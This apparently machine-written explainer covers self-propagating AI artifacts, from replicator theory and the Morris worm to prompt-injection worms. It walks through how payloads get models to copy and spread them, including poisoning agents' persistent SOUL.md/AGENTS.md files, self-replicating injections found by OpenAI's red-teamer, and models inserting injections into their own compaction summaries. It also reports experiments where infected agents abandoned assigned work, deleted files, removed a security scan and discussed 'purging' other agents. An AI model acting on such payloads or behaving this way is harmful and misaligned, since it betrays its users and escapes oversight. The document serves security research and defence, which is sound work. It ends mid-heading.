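# Self-propagating AI artifacts that spread without having any goals

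## What does it mean for something to spread without a goal?

A self-propagating AI artifact is a text or file, made by or for an AI system, that spreads because the machines and people that receive it copy it and pass it on. Examples include a prompt that leads a chatbot to repeat it and a leaked file of a trained model that strangers download and share again. Neither has a goal of spreading, because each is just a string of characters or numbers.

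A *replicator* is anything whose copies tend to resemble it and whose features affect how often others copy it. A *host* is the model, user, machine, or website that does the copying. The *payload* is the text or file that the host passes on, along with anything it makes the host do besides copying. "Host" and "payload" are common terms in the study of computer viruses. "Replicator" comes from evolutionary biology, where researchers had long ago explained how things can multiply without intending to.

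### Selection needs no intention

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and this difference is heritable, so parents who leave many offspring tend to have offspring who do too. The population evolves as long as all three conditions hold.

In the biologist Lewontin's account, any entities that vary, reproduce and pass on their differences may evolve. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, and noted that it could be cultural as well as genetic. He also did not require a struggle over scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes more common.

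His best illustration is an experiment with molecules that aren't alive. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and under some conditions it copied the faulty versions faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that inhibits copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute. When one version is copied faster, it fills the tube, even though none of the molecules has a goal.

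Richard Dawkins, who introduced the notion of replicators in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), started from the thing being copied rather than the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives his definition of a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A good replicator produces many accurate copies and lasts a long time, as a line of copies rather than as a single object. Genes depend on elaborate molecular machinery to copy them, much as a printed page depends on a photocopier.

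A blank sheet on the photocopier also meets that definition, which makes it too broad to be very useful. Dawkins therefore distinguished the "active" replicator, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Units and Levels of Selection* describes as having "some causal influence on its own probability of being propagated". A chain letter is an active replicator because its wording affects how many people copy it, even though it has no intentions. The word "selfish" in Dawkins's title is a metaphor for how versions of a gene compete for the same place on a chromosome.

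David Hull, a philosopher of biology, thought Dawkins's scheme still relied too heavily on genes inside organisms. He separated two roles. The replicator supplies what later copies inherit. The "interactor" faces its environment as a single unit, and how it fares determines which replicators multiply. *Units and Levels of Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the interactor as the thing on which selection acts directly. One entity can fill both roles, but with AI artifacts they are often filled by different things. A text is the replicator, and the system acting on the text is, roughly, the interactor.

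Dawkins proposed that tunes, beliefs and habits are replicators, like genes, and called them memes. Critics replied that people alter what they pass on far more than cells alter genes, and that memes have no clear boundaries. Researchers have since largely abandoned memetics, though other theories of cultural evolution absorbed parts of it. The first objection has less force for AI artifacts than it might seem. Computers copy files exactly. Hosts may retell some texts in their own words, but the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that Lewontin's conditions require only that offspring resemble their parents to some degree. Loose copying can therefore still support selection, though it makes it harder to say what has survived.

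### The quine, and self-copiers that nobody wrote

The simplest self-copier in computing is the quine, a program whose output is its own source code. A program cannot just hold its full text in quotation marks, because the quotation would have to contain itself, and so on without end. Instead, a quine usually stores the text of its instructions once and prints it twice, first as quoted data and then as instructions. Together the two printings make up the whole program.

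A quine has no plan and no representation of its future. It also cannot spread on its own, because a computer has to run each new copy. If every copy is perfect, there is no variation, so a population of quines can grow but cannot evolve.

People write quines deliberately, but self-copying programs can also arise without anyone writing them. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated "soup" of about 131,000 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a tiny language that includes instructions for copying a byte from one place to another. In each round, the simulation joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran the result and cut it in two again. No score rewarded copying or any other behaviour. Within 16,000 rounds, stable self-copiers had appeared in 40% of 1,000 runs. One of them reads the same in both directions, so when it writes itself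 backwards onto its neighbour, the copy is identical to the original.

Two years later some of the same researchers revised the explanation. The 2024 paper had credited the interaction between programs with producing the self-copiers. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that recognises a self-copier as soon as it appears, before it has spread, and used it to compare the soup with blind chance:

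| Method | Programs tested before the first self-copier (average) |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, useful bytes made more likely | 94,000 |

With a favourable mix of ingredients, then, chance alone produces self-copiers faster than the soup does. Interaction between programs is what allows self-copiers to take over. When the researchers blocked programs from combining copied pieces beyond a set limit, self-copiers still emerged but no longer filled the soup. A replicator's spread is therefore a separate event from its arrival and depends heavily on its surroundings.

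An important limit of these experiments is that people chose the languages, most of which make copying easy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no self-copiers arise in a minimal language called SUBLEQ, although such programs are possible there, possibly because the shortest ones people have written by hand in that kind of language are considerably longer than in the other languages. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) reports self-copiers arising from random programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, so the effect also occurs outside toy languages.

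### Language models as hosts

A *language model* is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Its *context* is the text it is given as input for its next output, including the user's request, the conversation so far, and any attached documents. Anything in the context can influence the output.

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools such as email, files and a command line, often over many steps. One agent's output frequently becomes part of another's context, as a message or a shared file, so text can pass from model to model with no person in between.

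*Prompt injection* occurs when a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user. An assistant that summarises an inbox receives both its user's request and a stranger's email as text, and may treat a command in the email as part of its job. If the command makes the assistant include the email in its replies, the assistant becomes a host for the email. How far the email spreads then depends on the average number of new hosts each host infects, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number.

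When a session ends, an agent loses everything in its context that it hasn't written down. Many agents can save information in a *persistent file*, which the agent can edit and its software loads into the context at the start of each session. The test agents in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) had two such files, modelled on those in OpenClaw, a popular framework for autonomous agents. MEMORY.md holds notes. SOUL.md describes who the agent is and what it is for, and is loaded directly into the agent's standing instructions. Text saved in either file can remain after the conversation it came from has ended.

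A model's *weights* are the numbers that make it up after training. They are stored in files like any other data, and anyone who has the files can run, copy and alter the model.

### Whose goal is it?

An AI artifact spreads without a goal when the artifact itself has no goals. The person who released it still has a purpose and the host that copies it still has goals, so asking what goal is behind the spread can conflate the three.

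In one experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues put six AI agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them instructions that instilled a devotion to whales and a drive to spread it. Several of the others took up the cause, neglected their assignment and began planning software to translate whale calls. The researchers wanted to measure how ideas spread. Their experiment changed these agents' goal from finishing code to helping whales, though the text that passed between the agents never had a goal itself.

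It would be wrong to conclude that nothing in this episode was goal-directed. An infected agent that recruits its colleagues is pursuing an end, and anyone watching it would be right to say so. But the pursuit takes place in the host, while the host is running with that text in its context or its files. The practical difference is considerable. A court can punish a designer and an engineer can retrain or warn a host, but there is nobody inside a text to deter or persuade. One can only block it or delete it. (An AI agent that copies its own weights to another machine in order to avoid deletion is a separate matter, because there the thing copied does have an aim once it runs.)

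People designed most of the known examples, including the whale payload, which explains where these artifacts came from but says less about why some versions succeed. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not tell in advance what wording would spread, so they had a language model vary a pool of candidate texts, tested the results on other agents and generated new variations from the ones that spread best. The researchers chose the cause the payload promoted, but much of its wording resulted from this selection.

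The more an artifact is copied, the less its original design explains about it, too. When payloads travelled along chains of agents, some lost most of the belief that researchers had put into them but kept spreading just as well. This change in content, which happens when hosts retell a payload instead of copying it word for word, is called *drift*. Something similar happened decades earlier in Tierra, a simulated computer built by the ecologist Thomas Ray and described in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). Ray wrote one self-copying program by hand and left its descendants to mutate while they competed for memory and processor time. Some descendants were parasites, programs that lived off other self-copiers and that nobody had designed.

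Selection explains little when there is no variation. If hosts copy a file exactly and only one version exists, its success depends on what its author put in it and what the hosts happen to be like. Even then, the copies may not do what the author intended.

### The 1988 Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program from a computer at MIT. It reached thousands of the some 60,000 computers then connected to the internet. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, called it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

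A worm is a program that runs independently and sends working copies of itself to other machines, while a virus attaches itself to other programs and runs only when they do. The Internet worm was a worm by this definition, but some people at the time wanted to reserve "worm" for harmless programs and call this one a virus. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) argues for naming such programs by how they spread, since intent and effect are both hard to judge.

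According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. His worm guessed passwords and exploited flaws to enter machines where he had no account, and he made it hard to detect and hard to kill. But he meant it to use little computing time and leave normal work undisturbed, since crashing machines would have given it away.

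The trouble came from the worm's rule for copying itself. Several copies on one machine would slow it down, so Morris designed each new copy to check whether another was already running. He worried that administrators would defeat the worm by setting their machines to always answer yes, so he had it copy itself anyway on every seventh yes. He also expected people to shut down their computers every week or two, which would clear out any surplus copies.

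One in seven was a rate, so it did not limit how many copies could build up on a machine. A machine that received 70 visits from other copies would end up with about ten extra worms, and the visits kept coming. One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempted infections from Cornell alone between midnight and 7:30 a.m. At one in seven, that many successful visits would have left about thirty extra copies. Morris had badly underestimated how often machines would be contacted.

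Spafford, who studied the code, described the rule a little differently, saying that one worm in seven never checked for others. On either account, the number of surplus copies grows with the number of arrivals. He also found that the check could fail on a heavily loaded machine, in which case the extra copies causing the load kept running.

The worm overloaded computers within hours. It infected a gateway computer at the University of Utah at 11:49 p.m., and over the next hour the machine's load, a count of processes waiting their turn, rose to 100. The normal load for such a machine at night was below 10. Princeton's main computer reached a load of 68 and crashed. At Purdue the next morning, Spafford found the machines too overloaded to display his email, which included a warning about the worm. He assumed the slowdown came from a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

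When Morris saw how fast the worm was multiplying, he wanted to stop it. He contacted a friend at Harvard, who at 3:34 a.m. posted anonymous instructions for doing so, but the network was so clogged that the message took well over 24 hours to get through. The worm kept copying itself after Morris changed his mind because nothing in the program depended on what he wanted.

Dealing with the worm cost each affected site between $200 and more than $53,000. Morris received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause damage. The Second Circuit held that the statute required them to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without authorization.

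The Morris worm's copies were all the same program, so there is no reason to think it evolved. It spread as far as it did because of what Morris had built into it, partly by mistake. The worm replicated without selection, and its spread shows that a replicator can do damage without having a goal or being made for a harmful purpose.

### Four kinds of AI artifact

In 2024 researchers named their worm Morris II, after the Morris worm. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* describes it as the first worm designed for systems built on generative AI. Morris II spreads through a self-replicating prompt. Such prompts are the closest relatives of the classic computer worm, because a model that reads one copies it into its output, and ordinary software delivers that output to the next model.

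Payloads carried by agents rely more on the host, which writes them into its files, treats them as part of its work and passes them to other agents, either word for word or in its own phrasing. A third kind spreads through users who repost a model's phrases or the personas it adopts. Developers collect these posts in training text, and later models pick up the phrases and personas from it.

Unlike the other artifacts, a weights file contains no instructions for whoever holds it. People copy it because they want to use the model.

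## How does a piece of text get an AI system to copy it and pass it on?

A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a web page and a stranger's email as one stream of text. It has no equivalent of the separation available in databases, where a programmer can send a command and a customer's name separately so that the database treats the name as a name, whatever characters it contains. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentWorm* that a passage can influence the model's output wherever it came from. Text that the model only had to read can therefore steer what it writes.

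Developers mark the source of each part of a model's input and train the model to put the developer's and the user's instructions first. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that models generally respect this ranking, but that sophisticated injections can still subvert it. The model has to judge each time which text to obey. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI has acknowledged that models cannot make this judgement reliably and that the problem will probably never be fully solved.

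This mattered less when a chatbot talked only with its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains that the content in a conversation may now come from many sources, including the internet. Agents also write to more places than chatbots did, including group chats and code comments, where other models may read the text.

Most prompt injections don't spread. An attacker who wants an assistant to leak a document needs one assistant to obey once. To spread, the text must also get the assistant to copy it somewhere another model will read it. The text doesn't need to carry a stored copy of its own instructions, as a quine does, because the assistant already has the whole text in its context and can quote it. People also routinely ask assistants to do work that can involve quoting, such as forwarding messages, summarising threads and leaving notes for whoever takes over a task.

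### The copying loop

A payload passes from one host to the next in four steps: entry, adoption, reproduction and delivery. All four can occur in an assistant that answers email.

Entry happens when the payload reaches the model's context. Sending the payload by email does not guarantee entry, because the assistant has to open the message or fetch it from storage. Adoption happens when the model follows the payload's instructions. An assistant that warns its user about a suspicious message has read the payload but not adopted it.

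Reproduction means the model writes the payload into its output, either word for word or in a version that still works. A host may adopt a payload and do the harm it calls for, yet leave out the part that would make the next reader copy it, which ends that line of copies. Delivery happens when software carries the output to another model, which brings the loop back to entry. If the assistant's draft appears only on its user's screen, the payload goes no further unless the user sends the draft on.

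A full hop requires all four steps to succeed, so its probability is the product of theirs. If each step works 90% of the time, a hop succeeds about 66% of the time. If one step works only 10% of the time and the others stay at 90%, the figure falls to about 7%. If any step never works, the payload cannot spread.

A failed step ends only that attempt, and a payload in a shared file or a busy channel may be read many times. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that this OpenAI model resisted 97.13% of attacks hidden in outside content. If every attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, a payload would have even odds of getting through at least once in about 24 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists a text once will often resist it again. The rates also depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6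 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that similar figures for an earlier model describe attacks in OpenAI's evaluations, not the odds of a real break-in.

The model largely determines adoption and reproduction, while the software around it largely determines entry and delivery. This distinction matters when interpreting the experiments, because in each one the researchers arranged some of the steps themselves and left the others to the models.

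### Early demonstrations

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built Morris II in 2024 to attack email assistants that use *retrieval-augmented generation*. These assistants store the messages they receive in a database. When drafting a new message, they search the database for relevant old ones and add them to the model's context. A poisoned email can therefore sit in the database until the assistant retrieves it while writing to somebody else.

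*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides the Morris II prompt into three parts. One gets the model to prioritize the text, another gets it to repeat the text, and the third is the harmful task. The researchers tested the prompt in a controlled setting with 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, taken from the company's public email archive. The assistants retrieved the poisoned message, repeated its instructions in new emails and added sensitive details from the victim's context. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Even at that modest rate, the prompt could spread because a busy mailbox sends many emails to many people.

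The researchers described the attack as "zero click", meaning that the recipient did not have to open an attachment or follow a link. The assistant still had to store, retrieve and use the message without anyone checking. An email program that asks its user to approve each draft would interrupt the loop before the message is sent, at least when the user reads the draft properly.

IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems* reports that the self-replicating prompts worked both in text and inside image files, but that the researchers did not test a publicly available email assistant. Morris II thus showed that a prompt can keep getting copied and passed on when an application handles messages in a certain way. The researchers did not estimate how many real applications do so.

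The artifact in *Agent Smith* (2024), by Xiangming Gu, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues, spread only through images. They simulated up to a million agents that could read both text and images, each with its own small album of images. In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album, asked a question about it and gave the image to the other, which added it to its own album.

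The researchers altered a single image and put it in one agent's album. The alteration made agents more likely to select that image and made them produce harmful output. Without further intervention, almost all the agents carried the image after 27 to 31 rounds of chat.

Much of this striking speed came from the rules of the simulation. Agents gave their chosen image to a partner in every conversation, and the software copied the file exactly, so the model never had to reproduce anything. To spread, the payload only had to be chosen from the agent's album. All the agents also ran the same model, and the researchers had tuned the image against that model with full access to its workings. A population of different models would probably be harder to infect with one picture. *Agent Smith* therefore shows how fast a payload can travel when delivery is automatic and every host has the same weakness.

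Companies often divide a task among several AI agents, so that one reads documents, another analyses them and a third writes or runs code. Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari studied this kind of system in *Prompt Infection* (2024). They put a payload in outside material that the first agent had to read, and the payload then passed from agent to agent along with the work. It could also make infected agents cooperate, for instance by having some collect private data and another send it out.

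Lee and Tiwari found that the systems remained vulnerable even when the agents did not share all their communications, since an agent that sees only its neighbour's output can still receive a payload from it. The payload travelled along the chain of command, and an agent couldn't do its job without reading its colleague's output.

Later demonstrations moved closer to products in daily use. AgentHopper targeted AI coding assistants and used *git* repositories, where programmers store a project's shared files and history. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which breaks prompt attacks into stages like those of conventional malware, reports that the repository both preserved the payload and passed it on. Repositories suit a replicator because they are meant to give everyone on a project the same files.

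The security company Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's links to outside services such as email and file storage, and called the attack ZombieAgent. Hidden commands could extract data, persist and spread like a worm. OpenAI patched the flaw on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

### AgentWorm and the files that agents load at every start

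A payload in Morris II has an effect only when the email assistant happens to retrieve it. Zhang and colleagues call earlier attacks of this type "stateless", which is slightly overstated, since the database does keep the poisoned message. A payload can persist much more effectively in an agent with persistent files.

They targeted OpenClaw, the framework whose files Papadopoulos and colleagues imitated for their whale experiment. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026 and can connect to over 50 messaging platforms. Its persistent files include SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, which contains the agent's operating rules. Both files become part of the agent's standing instructions, and OpenClaw does not check who wrote their contents.

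The attack has three phases. First, an agent reads the payload in a message, on a website or in an add-on, and saves it in AGENTS.md. Second, when the agent restarts, OpenClaw loads the file and the agent carries out the payload's task. Third, the saved text leads the agent to pass the payload on during its normal conversations. Once saved, the payload no longer looks like a stranger's message, because it is part of the rules the agent uses to handle such messages.

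The researchers ran an unmodified version of OpenClaw with its default settings. Several agents with separate files shared one physical machine and exchanged messages through software that imitated a chat channel. The researchers infected one agent by hand and let it try to infect another, in up to three attempts of up to eight conversational turns each. They tested three routes:

- a link to a website that hosts the payload,
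- an add-on, which OpenClaw calls a *skill*,
- a direct message containing the payload itself.

The researchers combined each of the three routes with three harmful tasks: collecting information about the host machine, wasting its computing power, and fetching further instructions from a website. They tested each of five models 50 times on every combination, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the payload, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and then included the payload in its answer to a harmless request. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded.

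| Model | Website | Add-on | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The attack's overall success rate has fallen as the work has grown. An early version reported 85% in 180 trials. On its March 2026 project page, *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), as the work was then called, reported 64.5% in 1,800 trials on four models. The latest version repeats those results unchanged and adds a fifth model, Nemotron, whose 56% lowers the average to 63%, so the attack did not become weaker between these two versions. The earlier drop is harder to explain, but Minimax alone scores close to 85% in the later trials, so testing a wider range of models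 may well account for most of it. The differences between the five models are more informative than the average, which depends heavily on which models are included.

Minimax and DeepSeek rarely refused. Most of their failures came from mechanical problems in processing the output, which offer no protection because a software update could fix them. GLM resisted websites and direct messages much better but failed to resist add-ons 90% of the time. Kimi resisted best on every route but still completed the whole cycle in two out of five trials.

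Add-ons are the common weakness. Any user can publish one on OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, which automatically scans packages for malware but does not require human review. An installed add-on has all the agent's privileges, and its setup instructions can tell the agent to change its core files. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models trust add-ons more than chat messages. This seems right for GLM and Nemotron, which did about 50 points worse against add-ons than against direct messages. It does not fit Minimax, which did slightly worse against direct messages.

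The 82% for add-ons may also somewhat overstate the attack's success. The researchers list pre-installed add-on packages among the scripted parts of the experiment, so to that extent the figure measures what an agent does with a malicious add-on, not how readily it would find and choose one on a marketplace with many others.

Repeated attempts raised the infection rate, so a failed step in the loop did not necessarily end the spread. DeepSeek's infection rate rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after up to three, and Kimi's rose from 22% to 40%. GLM's rose by only eight percentage points. The researchers suggest that randomness in the models' output explains much of the increase, because a model that refuses a request once may accept the same request later.

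Some agents spread the payload without carrying out the harmful task. Kimi saved the payload in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but carried out the task in only 48%, because it often refused to run the commands after restarting. Zhang and colleagues call such agents "asymptomatic carriers", and somebody who watches only for harmful actions would miss them.

On average, a payload's success depends more on its route than on what it does, but some models do react to what it asks of them. Zhang and colleagues' claim that success depends entirely on the route is therefore too strong. In their trials, across all models and routes, the information-gathering payload succeeded 69% of the time and the one that fetched instructions 57%. When GLM received them by direct message, those figures were 62% and 16%. With 50 trials per combination, chance alone can move a result by up to about 14 points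 either way, which is far too little to explain that gap.

#### How long it stays and how far it goes

A separate series of 90 trials tested whether infected agents would remove the payload. Each agent restarted five times. The payload was still in the file every time, and the agents carried out its task after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. They had no reason to remove the text, because nothing distinguished it from rules their owner had written.

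The researchers then let the payload pass along chains of up to five agents, with 30 chains for each route:

| Route | Average length of chain | Success per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 4.1 | 86% |
| Add-on | 4.8 | 96% |
| Direct message | 3.0 | 74% |

A website or an add-on delivers the same file to every agent, however long the chain is, but each agent has to write out a direct message again to pass it on. The wording grew vaguer and less commanding as the agents retold it, until one of them no longer followed it. This drift limits how far direct messages spread, though payloads that work by persuasion can survive a good deal of it.

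A payload that the agent writes out needs no outside support, but it can degrade as it is copied. If agents share the payload as a link or an add-on instead, it stays intact but depends on a single website or marketplace listing that somebody can take down.

#### How much of this would happen outside the laboratory?

The main success rate measures only part of a hop. Those trials counted propagation as successful if an infected agent's answer contained the payload, whether or not the next agent became infected. The chains provide evidence about that next infection, but from far fewer runs.

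The test channel was also unusually quiet. On a real platform, constant posts from people and other agents make each message less prominent, and a person may notice an agent telling other agents to edit their configuration. Messaging platforms shorten or filter long messages, and some owners switch on protections that OpenClaw leaves off by default. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the text to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each hop. They also used fixed message templates and did not test how much the exact wording mattered, so a different text might do better or worse on a given model.

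The weakness also exists outside OpenClaw. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on Hermes Agent, an independently developed framework that scans add-ons for suspicious commands and loads their full text only when an agent needs it. The scanner blocked the original payloads every time, but versions adapted to Hermes still succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the add-on route on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes's design lowered the success rate considerably, but it also lets a single change to SOUL.md affect every session on a machine, because all sessions share that file.

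*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes a separate attack that also used persistent files. It spread from one agent framework to another, over up to three hops, without any human action. Two groups thus found the same weakness, which is that an agent can rewrite files whose instructions it will later follow.

### What OpenAI found in its own models

Researchers who set out to build a worm created the payloads in these experiments. OpenAI gave a similar job to a model called GPT-Red. It is an automated *red-teamer*, a system that attacks other models so that developers can fix the weaknesses it finds. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the company's previous models as highly vulnerable to its attacks.

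On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the finding to 27 June. OpenAI was then using GPT-Red, its red-teaming model, to train GPT-5.6 against attacks. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) reports that the company gave GPT-Red its usual kind of goal and also required the injection to make the target repeat it in a public output channel. GPT-Red was to look for these injections mainly in tasks that connect a model to services such as email and calendars.

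OpenAI deliberately trained a model to find self-replicating texts. The result shows that an automated search can find them when somebody tells it to look, without a person writing them. This is closer to the breeding of payloads by Papadopoulos and colleagues than to the self-copiers that emerged from a soup of random programs without any reward for copying.

In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email containing a hidden injection and arrange a training session. The assistant replied to the English email in Spanish and quoted all of it, including the injection. Neither action would look alarming to most people. The copying is separate from the harmful task, and it worked here even though the task was trivial.

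The examples involving files were more destructive. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet made from data that contained text disguised as a system warning. The agent deleted a folder of reports and then copied the text into a file. In another, the text was disguised as a *compaction note*, a summary that an agent's software makes when the context is nearly full so that work can continue in a shorter context. The agent removed a security scan from the script that builds a piece of software. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, adds that some injections ended up in code comments, where the next coding assistant to open the file could read them.

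One example, in the workplace chat service Slack, split its instructions across several messages. The first contained no forbidden request and led the agent to others that seemed relevant. Those messages gradually drew the agent away from its user's request until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection. Splitting the instructions makes the attack harder to recognise from any single message. It also makes the payload less reliable at spreading, because a copy has little effect on the next host if that host cannot reach the other pieces.

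A red-teamer based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, produced the email and file attacks, which worked against targets based on the same model. In the Slack case, the target was GPT-5.5 and the attacker was GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The weakness is therefore not confined to small models, although these examples show only that such attacks can work, not how often they do.

Each example also stops after one agent has taken in the injection, followed it and written it where another agent could read it. As Cross points out, OpenAI did not show a second agent picking up the copy and repeating it. The examples therefore show the loop's entry, adoption and reproduction steps, but delivery to a new host and adoption there are inferred. That inference is reasonable for the email case, since the quoted message was complete and a similar assistant would probably have a similar weakness.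 But in AgentWorm, even agents running the same model did not follow the same text every time, so one successful copy is not yet evidence of a chain.

All the actions took place in training and evaluation environments with simulated tools, and OpenAI saw no effect outside them. Its post warned of a new type of attack, though a similar one, Morris II, had spread between email assistants two years earlier. OpenAI's work was new in finding such attacks by automated search, in its own models, across several kinds of everyday task. The company has since made self-replication one of the attacker's goals when it trains future models to resist injections.

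Another 2026 report from OpenAI concerns injections written by models rather than by an attacker. Willison, a programmer who has long followed prompt injection on his weblog, describes how OpenAI caught some models in training putting injections into their own compaction summaries. The software routinely passes such a summary to the same model as the start of its next context, so the model that wrote the injection was also the next to read it.

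## Can ideas spread from agent to agent, and do they change on the way?

A prompt injection succeeds when a model mistakes a stranger's text for its user's instructions. Agents can also pass something on because another agent has persuaded them to. Papadopoulos and colleagues call an idea or goal that spreads this way a *mind virus*, and the whale payload is one of their examples. Each agent that receives it reads an open message from a fellow agent, which it could ignore. The researchers developed their payloads by repeated selection, keeping the texts that spread best.

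### A team of coders and a chain of strangers

In the first of two set-ups, six agents shared a coding project, took subtasks from a queue and had 30 turns each. One agent carried the payload in its standing instructions and could only send private messages. The other five could run commands, edit files, message each other and keep notes in a private memory file. The researchers tried two mild causes, whale welfare and AI welfare. They also tried two harmful ones, AI supremacy over humans and the supremacy of a single country (China, America or Germany).

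An agent might discuss whales just to be agreeable, so the researchers looked at what it chose to save in its memory file. At the end of the session, each agent received a message that its context was about to disappear and had one turn to write down what mattered to it. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. Retelling a story about whales earned a 1. To earn a 3, the agent had to adopt the cause as its own, such as by proposing conservation measures or building a tool. The researchers had also tried judging the whole transcript, which gave noisy results, and questioning agents afterwards, which confused some models.

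This measure could overstate or understate how readily ideas spread. The agents' instructions encouraged them to note down teammates' ideas, which made it easier for a payload to reach the file. An agent that took up a cause without recording it also counted as uninfected. DeepSeek V3.2 counted as uninfected by the AI-welfare payload because it didn't write to its memory, which the researchers attribute mainly to a lack of ability.

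The second set-up, the *virus chain*, is a simplified model of a large network in which agents meet briefly and then forget each other. Each agent had its own computer, with an empty MEMORY.md and OpenClaw's default SOUL.md. An infected agent and a clean one met for ten turns each. The software then wiped the context, so the payload survived in the new agent only if that agent had saved it. Newly infected agents then met fresh partners, and the others dropped out. The researchers ran the same number of meetings at every hop, so the share that ended in infection estimates how contagious the payload still was at that distance from its source.

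Some payloads in the chain were requests for an action, while others promoted a belief. For the requests, a judge model checked whether the new agent's files reflected the payload and would probably lead the agent to spread it on waking. For beliefs, the researchers separately checked whether the files contained anything likely to spread further, regardless of its content, and asked the agent questions designed to bring out the original ideology. This let them detect payloads that kept spreading but no longer carried that ideology.

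### What helped and what got in the way

Harmful causes spread less easily than mild ones. In the coding team, the AI-welfare payload infected every model in the comparison except DeepSeek. The AI-supremacy payload infected Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Gemini agents that caught the AI-supremacy payload stopped working on their assignments and often wrote files and scripts meant to sustain the cause. Many also discussed isolating or "purging" other agents that had not joined. They rarely went further, and an agent ran a command to probe the network around its machine in only 1 trial in 20.

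The action payloads were more successful. Four spread on both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash: leaving a note that advertises a cryptocurrency, secretly altering a programming tool so that it marks files, deleting a user's files, and running a script from an unknown source. Their infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. A fifth, meant to send out secrets, failed completely on Haiku. Haiku accepted none of the harmful ideologies in the chain, yet it could be led to delete files and recruit others to do the same, so resistance to harmful ideas is evidently a poor guide to resistance to harmful actions.

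A model's general ability also doesn't determine how susceptible it is. Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action payloads. When the researchers put one in an agent's SOUL.md, the agent removed it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its SOUL.md was empty. But GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, a small and fast model. Most of these comparisons used payloads selected on Haiku or Gemini 3 Flash, so they may understate how vulnerable the other models would be to payloads selected against them. Sonnet is an exception, because the researchers also tried to select payloads against it and failed.

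The infection rate also depended on an agent's situation. Agents with an empty SOUL.md caught payloads more often than agents with the default one, while a ready-made personality, such as a pirate's, gave no reliable protection. Having a task lowered the infection rate, mainly by distracting infected agents, which would resume a half-finished project and not mention the payload to their new partner. Agents were also more suspicious when the researchers described the same conversation as taking place on a social network.

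The shape of the network had a large effect in the coding team. When the infected agent could reach only one colleague, who then had to persuade the rest, few of the others took up the cause. This was partly because the researchers had selected the payloads in teams where the first agent could message everyone, so a payload could do well without making a second hop. In the chain, where they selected payloads over two hops, many remained contagious for much longer.

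#### Where the payload sits

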